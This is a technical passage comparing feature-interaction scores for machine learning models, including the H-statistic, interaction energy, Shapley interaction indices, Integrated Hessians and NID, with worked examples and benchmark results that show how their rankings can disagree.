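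The defence is weaker for the indices in between. Faith-Shap at least has a definite purpose, which is to find the scores for single features and pairs that best reproduce the values of all the sets under one particular weighting. It is harder to think of a user who needs a share of $2/(t(t-1))$ rather than $1/(t-1)$. These indices were also not proposed as options among several. Dhamdhere and colleagues set out to identify the best explanation of a given order, and Tsai and colleagues present Faith-Shap as the natural extension of the Shapley value. According to *SHAP-IQ*, it is still an open question which index is the natural extension.

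### Detecting an interaction and attributing a prediction to it

Tsang and Liu, who helped develop NID, have a more basic objection to several of these scores. Their paper with Rambhatla, *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), argues that "an interaction's importance is not the same as its attribution". Their example is a negative text that contains the words "bad" and "awful". Suppose that "bad" alone lowers a model's sentiment score by 2, "awful" alone lowers it by 3, and both together lower it by 4. The interaction is $-4+2+3=+1$, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. Someone who sees a positive score for this pair may conclude that the two words make the text more favourable.

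Their framework, Archipelago, therefore uses separate formulas for the two tasks. To attribute a prediction, it puts the words of interest into an otherwise empty text and measures the change from the baseline, here $-4$. In the decomposition, this change is the sum of both main effects and the interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues call it a joint effect and distinguish it from an interaction, so their framework accommodates the objection. A joint effect can't be used to detect interactions, because additive features can also have a large one.

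To detect interactions, Archipelago computes the discrete derivative for a pair twice, once with the other features at their baseline values and once with them at their actual values. It divides each result by both features' distances from their baseline values, squares it, and averages the two squares. The score thus combines a pure and a full interaction, and the squaring stops them from cancelling. In the three-person vote, the score is 1 for every pair, while the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give 0.

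The shortcut can miss interactions that occur only when some of the other features are present and the rest are absent, because both derivatives can then be zero. A thorough version would average over all combinations of present and absent features, but their number grows exponentially. Tsang and colleagues assume such interactions are unlikely, because a baseline such as an empty word has no meaning for other words to interact with. This is reasonable for text, but less so for a table of customers, where the baseline may be an average age or income that the model treats like any other value.

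## How main effects, output scale and network weights change a ranking

The H-statistic and the interaction energy both measure a pair's own interaction term, but they can rank the same pairs in opposite orders because the H-statistic divides by a quantity that includes the pair's main effects. A ranking can also change when the analyst switches from log-odds to probabilities. A weight-based detector can rank pairs differently in two networks that make identical predictions.

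### Dividing by the main effects

For row $i$ of the data, let $S_i$ be the value of the pair's partial-dependence surface, and let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the values of the two single-feature curves, all shifted so that they average zero. Friedman and Popescu define the squared H-statistic in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* as

$$H^2=\frac{\sum_i (S_i-A_i-B_i)^2}{\sum_i S_i^2}.$$

Gao and Sun compute both sums on a grid that combines every value of one feature with every value of the other. On such a grid, the non-additive part of the surface averages zero along each row and each column, so its products with the main effects cancel. The variance of the surface then splits into two pieces, and

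$$H^2=\frac{\Delta}{M+\Delta}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the interaction energy, and $M$ is the main-effect energy, the variance of one feature's curve plus the variance of the other's. In the house-price example, averaging over the four houses and counting in thousands, the interaction of 25 gives $\Delta=25^2=625$. The size and location effects of 75 and 50 give $M=75^2+50^2=8{,}125$, so $H^2=1/14$. If the size and location effects were only 25 each, the same interaction would give $H^2=1/3$.

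Suppose that pair $u$ has more interaction energy than pair $v$, so $\Delta_u>\Delta_v>0$. Gao and Sun prove that $H^2$ ranks $v$ first exactly when

$$\frac{M_u}{\Delta_u}>\frac{M_v}{\Delta_v}.$$

The proof subtracts one score from the other:

$$H_u^2-H_v^2=\frac{\Delta_uM_v-\Delta_vM_u}{(M_u+\Delta_u)(M_v+\Delta_v)}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the difference is negative exactly when $\Delta_vM_u>\Delta_uM_v$. Dividing both sides by $\Delta_u\Delta_v$ gives the condition. If every pair had the same main-effect energy, the two rankings would be identical.

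Gao and Sun's example is the function $10x_1+x_1x_2+\varepsilon x_3x_4$, with four independent features that are $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. Averaging over $x_3$ and $x_4$ removes the last term, so the surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $10x_1+x_1x_2$, with $M=100$, $\Delta=1$ and $H^2=1/101$. The surface for $x_3$ and $x_4$ is $\varepsilon x_3x_4$, with $M=0$, $\Delta=\varepsilon^2$ and $H^2=1$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the second pair's $\Delta$ is a millionth of the first pair's, but its $H^2$ is 101 times as large. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller still leaves $H^2$ at 1, because multiplying a surface by a nonzero constant doesn't change $H^2$.

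The term $\varepsilon x_3x_4$ stands for a small error in a fitted model. As the model improves, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and the predictions converge to the truth, but $H^2$ still ranks the spurious pair first, whereas the energy ranking becomes correct. Let $d$ be the square root of the smallest energy among the pairs that truly interact, and let $e$ be the largest root-mean-square error in any pair's estimated surface. Removing the main effects from a surface cannot increase its error, so the square root of the estimated energy is at most $e$ for a pair that does not interact and at least $d-e$ for one that does. Once $e$ is less than $d/2$, every interacting pair ranks above every non-interacting pair.

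### Reversals in fitted models

Gao and Sun measured how often such reversals occur in models trained with XGBoost, a program for boosted decision trees. They used data from functions with known interactions and recorded the energy and $H^2$ for every pair of features in 96 runs. They then made 353,744 comparisons, each between a pair that interacts in the function and a pair from the same run that does not. The interacting pair had the higher energy in 99.4% of the comparisons, and $H^2$ reversed the order in 7.5% of those. In the reversed comparisons, the median of $M/\Delta$ was 736 for the interacting pairs and 103 for the non-interacting pairs, which correspond to $H^2$ values of about 0.001 and 0.01.

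A reversal rate of 7.5% can push a true pair far down the ranking, because false pairs far outnumber true ones. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs. If ten of them are real, a true pair that ranks below 7.5% of the other 425 has about 32 false pairs above it, well outside the top 15. In one run of this size, the ten true pairs had the ten highest energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by $H^2$. The other ten were pairs of features that have no effect on the outcome, with energies four to five orders of magnitude below that of the weakest true pair. Across the 96 runs, 88% of the false pairs in the $H^2$ top 15 joined two such features. Without the division, the share of true pairs that ranked in the top 15 rose from 0.48 to 0.88.

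The criticism is older than this experiment. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, proved that the H-statistic's denominator depends on the main effects, and warned that the pair with the highest value may not have the strongest interaction. They simulated data from

$$x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3+x_1x_2x_3,$$

with features spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, and fitted a linear model with the correct terms. In this function $x_2$ interacts equally with $x_1$ and $x_3$, and on average the H-statistic gave both pairs the same score. When they cut the main effect of $x_1$ to 0.1, its score with $x_2$ rose, although no interaction had changed. For the exact function, $H^2$ goes from 1/7 to about 1/4. In another version with small main effects, both pairs scored close to 1 even though one interaction was twice as strong as the other.

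Correlation can also distort the denominator of the H-statistic if the sums run over data points instead of a grid. Herbinger and colleagues set the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to about 0.9, which nearly doubles the variance of $x_1+x_2$. The H-statistic for this pair then fell below that for $x_2$ and $x_3$.

In a more complex function with ten features, the H-statistic usually missed an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one of the two models that Herbinger and colleagues fitted. The cause is probably averaging over $x_3$, not the large main effect of $x_1$ that they suggest. The only term that joins $x_1$ and $x_2$ equals $2x_3$ when both are positive and zero otherwise. Since $x_3$ averages zero, this term disappears from the surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$. The energy would also miss the interaction, because both scores are pure.

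### The case for a share

Friedman and Popescu designed the H-statistic to test whether an interaction is present, but warned that it may not reflect how much the interaction matters to the model. For analysts who want only influential interactions, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* suggests dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions instead. That denominator is the same for every pair, so this ranks pairs by their energies.

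They also advised checking only features that matter to the model overall. In their simulation, with 8 relevant features and 92 irrelevant ones, no irrelevant feature had more than 5% of the importance of the relevant ones. A similar screen would probably have removed most of the false pairs that Gao and Sun found. It would not help when all the features are relevant and their main effects differ in size, as in Herbinger and colleagues' simulation.

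A share also has no units. Restating house prices in thousands divides every energy by a million but leaves $H^2$ unchanged, so an analyst can compare $H^2$ between models that predict different quantities. The comparison is hard to interpret, because two models with identical interactions get different values if their main effects differ. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that it is unclear which values of the H-statistic count as high or low. Dividing the square root of the energy by the standard deviation of the model's predictions also removes the units, and it preserves the order of the energies. Gao and Sun do this when they set a minimum strength for an interaction.

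Friedman and Popescu did provide a way to judge whether a value is high, by estimating what the statistic would be if the data had no interactions. For a numerical outcome, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fit an additive model to the data.
2. Shuffle its errors among the rows and add them to its predictions, which gives artificial outcomes without interactions.
3. Train the full model again on these outcomes, with the same settings, and compute the H-statistic.
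4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compare the original value with the mean and standard deviation of the new ones.

Their examples use ten repetitions. On data about Boston-area neighbourhoods, they found strong evidence that the number of rooms interacts with air pollution and with the pupil-teacher ratio in predicting house values. A spurious pair like $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the earlier example would lose its advantage if the refitted models also gave it a high value.

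The procedure works less well for choosing among a thousand pairs. Gao and Sun ran it with 100 refits on data with 50 features, where 3 of the 1,225 pairs interact. It returned an average of 74 pairs, more than 95% of them false. Most of the false pairs again joined two irrelevant features. For such pairs, $H^2$ is a ratio of two numbers close to zero, so it varies widely from one fit to the next. This test was harsher than Friedman and Popescu recommended, because Gao and Sun included every pair without screening the features first. They also assumed that the refitted values follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, they would have had to count how many refits exceeded the original value, and confirming three pairs would have required about 63,000 refits.

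### Log-odds, probabilities and hazards

Adding any function of a single feature to the model leaves every energy unchanged, so a ranking by energy is independent of main effects in this sense. This holds only on the scale where the function is added. Many classifiers compute log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and then convert them to the probability $p$. Suppose the log-odds are $-3+2a+2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1.

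| $a$ | $b$ | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |

In log-odds, each feature adds 2 whatever the value of the other, so there is no interaction. In probability, $b$ adds 0.22 when $a$ is 0 and 0.46 when $a$ is 1. The interaction is $0.731-0.269-0.269+0.047$, or about 0.24.

The constant also affects the interaction on the probability scale. With $-2$ in place of $-3$, the probabilities are 0.119, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.881, and the interaction is exactly zero. With $-1$, it is about $-0.24$. The two features have the same effect on the log-odds in all three models, which differ only in how common the outcome is.

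The interaction comes from the curvature of the conversion. If $\eta$ is the model's output in log-odds and $g$ converts it to a probability, then for continuous features

$$\frac{\partial^2 g(\eta)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}=g'(\eta)\frac{\partial^2\eta}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}+g''(\eta)\frac{\partial\eta}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial\eta}{\partial x_j}.$$

The first term is the rescaled log-odds interaction. The second grows with the product of the two features' slopes and can be large even when the log-odds are additive. Features with strong main effects therefore tend to gain the largest interactions when the output scale changes. But $H^2$ divides by the main effects, so it ranks the same features lower.

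A change of scale can also reverse the order of two pairs. If we add a term $0.5cd$ to the log-odds above, where $c$ and $d$ are also 0 or 1, then $c$ and $d$ are the only features that interact in log-odds. In probability, with a baseline of zero for every feature, the interaction is 0.03 for $c$ and $d$ and 0.24 for $a$ and $b$.

Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove a similar result for models that predict the time until an event such as death. These models can output the hazard, which is the rate of the event at time $t$ among people who have not yet had it, and survival, which is the probability of reaching time $t$ without the event. The widely used Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard by $\exp(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots)$, so its standard form is additive in the log hazard. Langbein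 and colleagues show that when the features are independent, the functional decompositions of the same model's hazard and survival contain interactions.

For example, suppose two risk factors each double the hazard. People with neither, one or both factors have hazards of 1, 2 and 4 times the baseline, so the interaction in the hazard is $4-2-2+1=1$ times the baseline. Doubling the hazard squares the survival probability. When 90% of people with neither factor are alive, 81% of those with one factor and 66% of those with both are alive, so the interaction in survival probability is about $-0.06$. When survival with neither factor has fallen to 50%, it is 25% with one factor and 6% with both, and the interaction is about $+0.06$. The interaction changes sign when survival with neither factor drops below about 62%, although each factor's effect on the log-hazard stays constant.

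The right scale depends on how someone will use the result. Gao and Sun look for interactions in the logarithm of an insurer's claim rate because the tariff is additive on that scale. A health official who wants to know how many cases a programme would prevent needs probabilities. If the effects in the table are causal, removing $b$ prevents about 462 cases per 1,000 people who have $a$, but 222 per 1,000 who don't. Anyone comparing two detectors on a classifier should first check that both used the same scale.

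### Scores that depend on how a network computes its function

The scores discussed so far in this section depend only on the model's predictions and the data. NID uses the weights of a neural network instead. Tsang and colleagues score a pair as

$$\omega_{ij}=\sum_s z_s\,\min\left(|W_{si}|,|W_{sj}|\right),$$

where $s$ runs over the units of the first hidden layer and $W_{si}$ is the weight from feature $i$ into unit $s$. The factor $z_s$ measures the unit's connection to the output. To compute it, NID multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then adds up the paths. For ReLU networks, $z_s$ is an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the unit's value.

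Tsang and colleagues chose the minimum of the two incoming weights after comparing it with five other kinds of average on ten test functions. They also give a mathematical reason for it. Over the square where both features lie between $-1$ and $1$, they approximate the single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2)$ by the closest quadratic function. Let $m$ be the smaller of $|\alpha_1|$ and $|\alpha_2|$, and let $r$ be $m$ divided by the larger. The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ in the quadratic function then has absolute value

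$$\frac34\left(1-\frac{r^2}{5}\right)m.$$

The factor in front of $m$ always lies between 0.6 and 0.75, so for one unit the minimum tracks the strength of the interaction well. But interactions from different units can cancel, and NID adds up their strengths without accounting for this.

The function $x_1+x_2$ has no interaction. A ReLU network can represent it in at least two ways:

| Network | NID score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
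|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ | 2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ | 0 |

In the first network, both features enter both units, and all incoming and outgoing weights have absolute value 1, so each unit adds 1 to NID's score. In the quadratic approximation, the units contribute $0.6x_1x_2$ and $-0.6x_1x_2$, which cancel, but NID uses absolute values, which discard the signs. In the second network, each unit receives only one feature, so every minimum is zero. The two networks give the same output for every input, and the interaction energy is zero for both.

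Tsang and colleagues give the general form of the first network and accept it as a legitimate counterexample. They consider it highly unlikely in practice, because random fluctuations would keep the weights of the two units from matching exactly. However, a near match is almost as misleading. If the weights into the second unit are $-0.99$, the network computes $0.99(x_1+x_2)+0.01\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$. Only the last term contains an interaction. NID would score that term 0.01 if it were a single unit, but it gives the network 1.99.

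Cancellation is unnecessary when the features have a limited range. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+2)-2$ equals $x_1+x_2$, because the input to the unit is never negative. NID gives this network a score of 1, since its formula does not include the constants inside the units. Any larger constant also works if the network subtracts it at the end, so this solution does not depend on a coincidence between weights.

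NID can also miss a real interaction, because it looks for shared units only in the first hidden layer. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-1\right).$$

Given binary inputs, this network outputs 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The features interact, but NID gives the pair a score of zero because the network combines them only in the second layer. Tsang and colleagues restricted NID to the first layer for speed and found that this was enough for good results in their tests.

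Two networks can thus make identical predictions but have different NID rankings. This makes NID risky for comparing equally accurate networks, since their scores may differ only because their weights are arranged differently. Models built from decision trees raise a similar problem. Friedman and Popescu caution that rules involving several features can cancel when a model combines them, so a model that contains such rules may not contain an interaction.

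### Sparsity penalties and separate networks for main effects

Tsang and colleagues try to prevent misleading arrangements during training. They give each feature its own small network and add the outputs of these networks to that of the main one. They also apply a sparsity penalty to the main network only, which increases the loss in proportion to the absolute size of its weights and so pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Because the small networks are not penalised, training favours putting main effects in them.

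The penalty alone would not fix the example of $x_1+x_2$, because the absolute weights add up to 6 in the network that scores 2 and to 8 in the network that scores 0. The penalty therefore favours the misleading network, and rescaling the units to reduce both totals does not change this. With a separate network for each feature, the model can represent $x_1+x_2$ without using the main network.

Tsang and colleagues tested the separate networks on ten functions and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The average AUC was 0.92 with or without the separate networks, but individual functions changed. With the separate networks, the AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.996 on one function and from 0.79 to 0.85 on another. In both, the main network had previously modelled main effects as spurious interactions. On a third function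 the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.70. That function contains $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$, which three separate parabolas can approximate, so the separate networks modelled much of the interaction. The low scores may have described the trained model accurately, since it had replaced a real interaction with main effects.

Both remedies require control over training, so an auditor who receives a finished network would have to retrain it. The scores would then describe the new network, which may not contain the same interactions.

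## One function ranked by seven scores

A small function is enough to make seven of these scores disagree:

$$f = 4x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + 1.2x_3x_4 + 3x_5x_6x_7.$$

The seven features are independent, and each is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The baseline is 0, which is also every feature's mean. Of the 21 pairs, five interact: (1,2), (3,4), and the three pairs in the last term. Those three are interchangeable, so (5,6) can represent them all. Features 5 and 6 have no term of their own and interact only through the term they share with $x_7$.

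This setup rules out two causes of disagreement. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that baseline, marginal and conditional filling-in give the same values for a function like this one, so the treatment of absent features cannot affect the results. Each term also has the same absolute size in every case, so averaging absolute values gives the same ranking as averaging squares.

### The seven calculations

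The H-statistic and the interaction energy are both computed from the partial-dependence surface. For (1,2), averaging over the other features leaves $4x_1+2x_1x_2$. The main-effect energy is $4^2=16$ and the interaction energy is $2^2=4$, so $H^2=4/20=0.2$. For (3,4), the surface is $1.2x_3x_4$. The interaction energy is $1.2^2=1.44$, and $H^2=1$ because there are no main effects. For (5,6), $x_7$ averages to zero, so the surface is flat. The interaction energy is 0, and $H^2$ is undefined because it is $0/0$.

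The three Shapley indices average the pair's discrete derivative over sets of other features. For (1,2) this derivative is $2x_1x_2$ whichever other features are present, so all three indices give an absolute score of 2. For (3,4) they all give 1.2. For (5,6) the derivative is $3x_5x_6x_7$ if $x_7$ is present and 0 if it is absent, so each index gives the pair a share of the three-way term. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap give it one half, for a score of 1.5, and Shapley-Taylor gives it one third, for a score of 1.

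Integrated Hessians gives each ordered pair $1/t^2$ of a product of $t$ features. The scores are therefore $2/4=0.5$ for (1,2), $1.2/4=0.3$ for (3,4) and $3/9=1/3$ for (5,6).

The last score is the mean squared second derivative. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu define two numeric features as interacting if this value is above zero. Its size can also serve as a score. The derivatives for the three pairs are 2, 1.2 and $3x_7$, so the mean squares are 4, 1.44 and 9.

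| Score | (1,2) | (3,4) | (5,6) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H^2$ | 0.2 | 1 | undefined | (3,4), (1,2) |
| Interaction energy | 4 | 1.44 | 0 | (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) |
| Shapley interaction index, mean absolute | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | (1,2), (5,6), (3,4) |
| Shapley-Taylor, mean absolute | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) |
| Faith-Shap, mean absolute | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | (1,2), (5,6), (3,4) |
| Integrated Hessians, one ordered pair, mean absolute | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 | (1,2), (5,6), (3,4) |
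| Mean squared second derivative | 4 | 1.44 | 9 | (5,6), (1,2), (3,4) |

Every pair ranks first under at least one score. The differences in rank are larger in a full ranking, because (5,7) and (6,7) always tie with (5,6). The pair (3,4) ranks second by energy but fifth by the Shapley interaction index, so an analyst who kept the top four pairs by that index would drop it.

### The effect of the denominator

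The H-statistic and the energy use the same surfaces, and they order (1,2) and (3,4) differently only because $H^2$ divides by the surface's total variation. The term $4x_1$ adds 16 to the denominator for (1,2), while (3,4) has no main effects, so its $H^2$ is 1. Even if the coefficient of $x_1$ were 0.1 instead of 4, $H^2$ for (1,2) would be $4/4.01$, or about 0.998, and (3,4) would still rank higher.

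The undefined score for (5,6) usually disappears when an analyst estimates $H^2$ from data. Suppose that 52 of 100 rows have $x_7=1$ and 48 have $x_7=-1$. The sample mean of $x_7$ is then 0.04 rather than 0, and the estimated surface for (5,6), apart from a constant, is

$$3\times 0.04\,x_5x_6 = 0.12\,x_5x_6.$$

On the grid of the four combinations of $x_5$ and $x_6$, with equal weights, this surface has no main effects. Its energy is 0.0144, a hundredth of (3,4)'s, but its $H^2$ is exactly 1. $H^2$ is also 1 for any other nonzero sample mean. With 100 rows, the mean is exactly zero in about 8% of samples, so (5,6) ties with (3,4) for first place in the other 92%.

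More data do not help, because $H^2$ stays at 1 even as the estimated energy, which averages $9/N$ for $N$ rows, shrinks towards zero. The exception is when the sample happens to balance exactly, as the sample did for the vanishing term in Gao and Sun's example.

Friedman and Popescu's original estimate of $H^2$ sums over the rows of data instead of a grid, and it can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true share. This happens because it subtracts single-feature curves that have their own sampling errors. The curve for $x_5$, for example, is $3x_5$ times the sample mean of $x_6x_7$. If that mean and the mean of $x_5x_7$ are also 0.04, the estimate for (5,6) is about 3.

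$x_5$ and $x_6$ do interact in $f$, but the high score for (5,6) comes from an accidental imbalance in $x_7$ and doesn't measure the strength of that interaction.

### The credit given to the three-way term

The other six scores all put (1,2) above (3,4). They differ only in the position of (5,6), which depends on how much of the three-way term each one credits to a pair. Replacing the coefficient 3 with a variable $c$ shows how large the term must be before (5,6) overtakes the other pairs:

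| Score | (5,6) passes (3,4) when $c$ exceeds | (5,6) passes (1,2) when $c$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | never | never |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3.6 | 6 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Shapley interaction index, Faith-Shap | 2.4 | 4 |
| Mean squared second derivative | 1.2 | 2 |

If $c$ is below 1.2, all six scores give the same ranking. If $c$ is above 6, (5,6) ranks first on every score except the energy. The example uses $c = 3$, which is between these thresholds, so the scores disagree.

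The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap agree here because the term has three features. If the last term of $f$ were the four-feature term $3.8x_5x_6x_7x_8$, the Shapley interaction index would give (5,6) a third of 3.8, or 1.27, and rank it above (3,4), while Faith-Shap would give it three tenths, or 1.14, and rank it below.

Integrated Hessians ranks (5,6) above (3,4) for a different reason. It gives an ordered pair $1/9$ of the three-way term, less than Shapley-Taylor's $1/3$, but only $1/4$ of the pair's own term, so the three-way term has a relative weight of $4/9$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a modified version that assigns main effects and pairwise terms in full and applies Integrated Hessians only to the rest. With both orders of a pair combined, it gives 2 to (1,2), 1.2 to (3,4) and $2\times3/9=0.67$ to (5,6). This moves (5,6) from second place to third without changing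 the formula for three-way terms.

The mean squared second derivative puts (5,6) first because it counts the three-way term in full. For features that are $-1$ or $1$, it equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain the pair, so it matches Hooker's superset measure, the full counterpart of the energy.

The insurer and the auditor would want different rankings. If the insurer approximates $f$ with main effects and a table for one pair, the table reduces the mean squared error by that pair's interaction energy, which is 4 for (1,2), 1.44 for (3,4) and 0 for (5,6). The auditor would miss one of the strongest dependencies in the function if (5,6) scored zero. Raising $x_5$ from $-1$ to $1$ changes the prediction by $6x_6x_7$, so for a fixed $x_7$ the effect reverses when $x_6$ changes sign.

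### Scores that need more than the predictions

The derivative scores in the table assume that $f$ is a polynomial, although the features only take the values $-1$ and $1$. At both values $x_1^3$ equals $x_1$, so replacing $2x_1x_2$ with $2x_1^3x_2$ leaves every prediction on the data unchanged but raises the mixed derivative from 2 to 6. Its mean square for (1,2) becomes 36, which moves the pair from second place to first, while the pair's Integrated Hessians score falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The other five scores stay the same.

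For categorical features, Friedman and Popescu suggest using finite differences instead of derivatives. For (1,2), this is the discrete derivative across the four combinations of $-1$ and $1$, divided by 4, the product of the two step lengths. It equals 2 for both versions of the function, so the mean square is 4 again. Finite differences are the safer choice for features with only two values.

NID has no row in the table because its score depends on which network represents $f$. Suppose we add the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_4+2)$ to a network, along with single-feature units and a constant that cancel its output. This would raise the score for (3,4) without changing any prediction. If the added unit had a large enough outgoing weight, (3,4) would rank first, and the same method works for any other pair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn analyze only scores that depend on the function and not on how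 a model implements it, which excludes methods like NID.

### When the scores agree

Removing the three-way term and the large main effect leaves $2x_1x_2+1.2x_3x_4$. Six of the scores now rank (1,2) first. $H^2$ is 1 for both pairs, because neither has any main effects, so it does not contradict the others but does not rank the pairs either. Giving both pairs a small main effect of equal size breaks the tie. For

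$$x_1+x_3+2x_1x_2+1.2x_3x_4,$$

each surface has a main-effect energy of 1, and all seven scores agree:

| Score | (1,2) | (3,4) |
|---|---|---|
| $H^2$ | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Interaction energy | 4 | 1.44 |
| Each of the three Shapley indices | 2 | 1.2 |
| Integrated Hessians, one ordered pair | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean squared second derivative | 4 | 1.44 |

The values still differ, but every score now increases with the absolute size of the pair's coefficient, so the rankings must match.

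The three Shapley indices rank the pairs the same way if the function has no terms involving more than two features and the indices all use the same filling-in rule. For $H^2$ to give that ranking too, the pairs must also have similar main effects, or at least ones that do not reverse the order.

Scores based on raw derivatives need features on comparable scales. Suppose an analyst records $x_3$ and $x_4$ in units twice as large, so that their values become $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The coefficient of $x_3x_4$ must rise from 1.2 to 4.8 to keep the predictions the same. The mean squared second derivative for (3,4) then rises from 1.44 to 23.04, which puts the pair ahead of (1,2). The other six scores do not change, because they measure differences in the prediction or, like Integrated Hessians, multiply the derivative by the distance from the baseline.

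For the scores to agree, the strength of each interaction must also vary across cases in a similar way. Suppose $x_3$ and $x_4$ are each 0 half of the time and otherwise $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and their term is $6x_3x_4$. The term is then 0 in three quarters of cases and $6$ or $-6$ in the rest. Its mean absolute value is 1.5, below the 2 for (1,2), but its energy is 9, above the 4 for (1,2). The averaged Shapley scores therefore rank (1,2) higher, while the energy ranks (3,4) higher because it gives more weight to strong interactions that affect few cases than to moderate ones that affect every case.

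When features are correlated, the filling-in rule can add further disagreements, as the earlier examples with $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ showed.

Analysts do not know a fitted model's formula, but they can check for higher-order terms by computing a pair's pure and full interactions over many cases, using the same filling-in rule for both. In $f$, the pure and full interactions of (1,2) both have an absolute size of 2, while those of (5,6) have absolute sizes of 0 and 3. A gap like this means the pair's rank will depend on how the chosen score treats higher-order terms. One case is not enough because higher-order terms can cancel, as $x_5x_6x_7$ and $-x_5x_6x_8$ do whenever $x_7$ and $x_8$ are equal.

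## Tests on functions with known interactions

Real datasets don't come with a list of which features interact, so researchers test detectors on data generated from a function they wrote themselves. They train a model on the data and check how highly the detector ranks the pairs that interact in the function. A detector that works correctly can still score low if the model didn't learn the interaction, or if the researchers labelled the pairs using a different definition of interaction from the detector's.

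### Several detectors on the same models

Gao and Sun separate the model's errors from the detector's by applying several detectors to the same fitted models. They used twelve functions: a benchmark by Friedman, a smooth function, and F1 to F10, the ten functions Tsang and colleagues used to test NID. They repeated each run with 32 random seeds, using 10,000 rows each time. They report recall as the share of true pairs that rank in the top 15. They also report average precision: for each true pair, they compute the share of true pairs among all pairs ranked at or above it, then average these shares.

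| Model | Detector | Recall in the top 15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | interaction energy | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP, the fast Shapley method for trees | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | $H^2$ | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| softplus network | interaction energy | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| softplus network | Integrated Hessians | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| softplus network | NID | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The energy is a pure score and TreeSHAP is a Shapley score, but they do almost equally well. On these functions, how a score treats higher-order terms makes little difference to its average result, although the two scores may miss different pairs.

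The energy detected 88% of the interactions in the same XGBoost models, so the low recall of $H^2$ comes from the score itself. The $H^2$ values may still be accurate measures of shares of each surface's variation.

NID's poor result is harder to excuse, because its developers designed it to find interacting pairs, and the other two detectors found nearly all of these pairs in the same networks. NID may do worse on networks trained without the sparsity penalty that Tsang and colleagues used.

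In NID's original test, Tsang and colleagues compared it with four older methods on 30,000 rows, each with ten features, from each of F1 to F10. NID had an average AUC of 0.92. Additive Groves, which compares tree models that can and cannot use a given interaction, averaged 0.87, the H-statistic 0.76, two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) 0.72 and a sparse regression with product terms 0.70. These methods did not share a fitted model, so the differences also reflect how well each model learned the function.

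AUC is also more lenient than recall when there are many pairs. An AUC of 0.92 means that, on average, 8% of the false pairs rank above a true pair. If ten pairs are true, that is about three false pairs when there are ten features, but 34 when there are 30.

### Results from separate implementations

Gao and Sun list six more methods separately, because they ran these as reference implementations and not on the shared models:

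| Implementation | Recall in the top 15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP-IQ | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Archipelago | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| hstats, a package for the H-statistic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| iterative random forests | 0.44 | 0.22 |

TreeSHAP-IQ matches TreeSHAP in the first table, and hstats is within 0.02 of $H^2$ there. Archipelago has higher recall than SHAP-IQ but lower average precision, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure.

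Faith-Shap's definition probably didn't cause its low score. It gives a pair the same share of a three-feature term as the Shapley interaction index does, and a similar share of a four-feature term (0.30 against 0.33). This small difference can hardly explain a fall in recall from 0.87 to 0.56. Estimation error is a more likely cause, because an exact calculation for 30 features needs the values of about a billion feature sets. Differences in the fitted models or the filling-in rule could also have contributed.

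### What F1 to F10 count as an interaction

F1 to F10 mix pairwise and higher-order terms. F5, for example, is

$$x_8x_9x_{10}+|x_6+x_7|+e^{(x_4+x_5)/2}+\frac{1}{1+x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2}.$$

A pair counts as true if its features appear together in a term, so each three-feature term in F5 produces three true pairs. F5 has eight true pairs, and the ten functions have 104 in total, with 6 to 15 each. A perfect ranking would therefore place all of a function's true pairs in the top 15.

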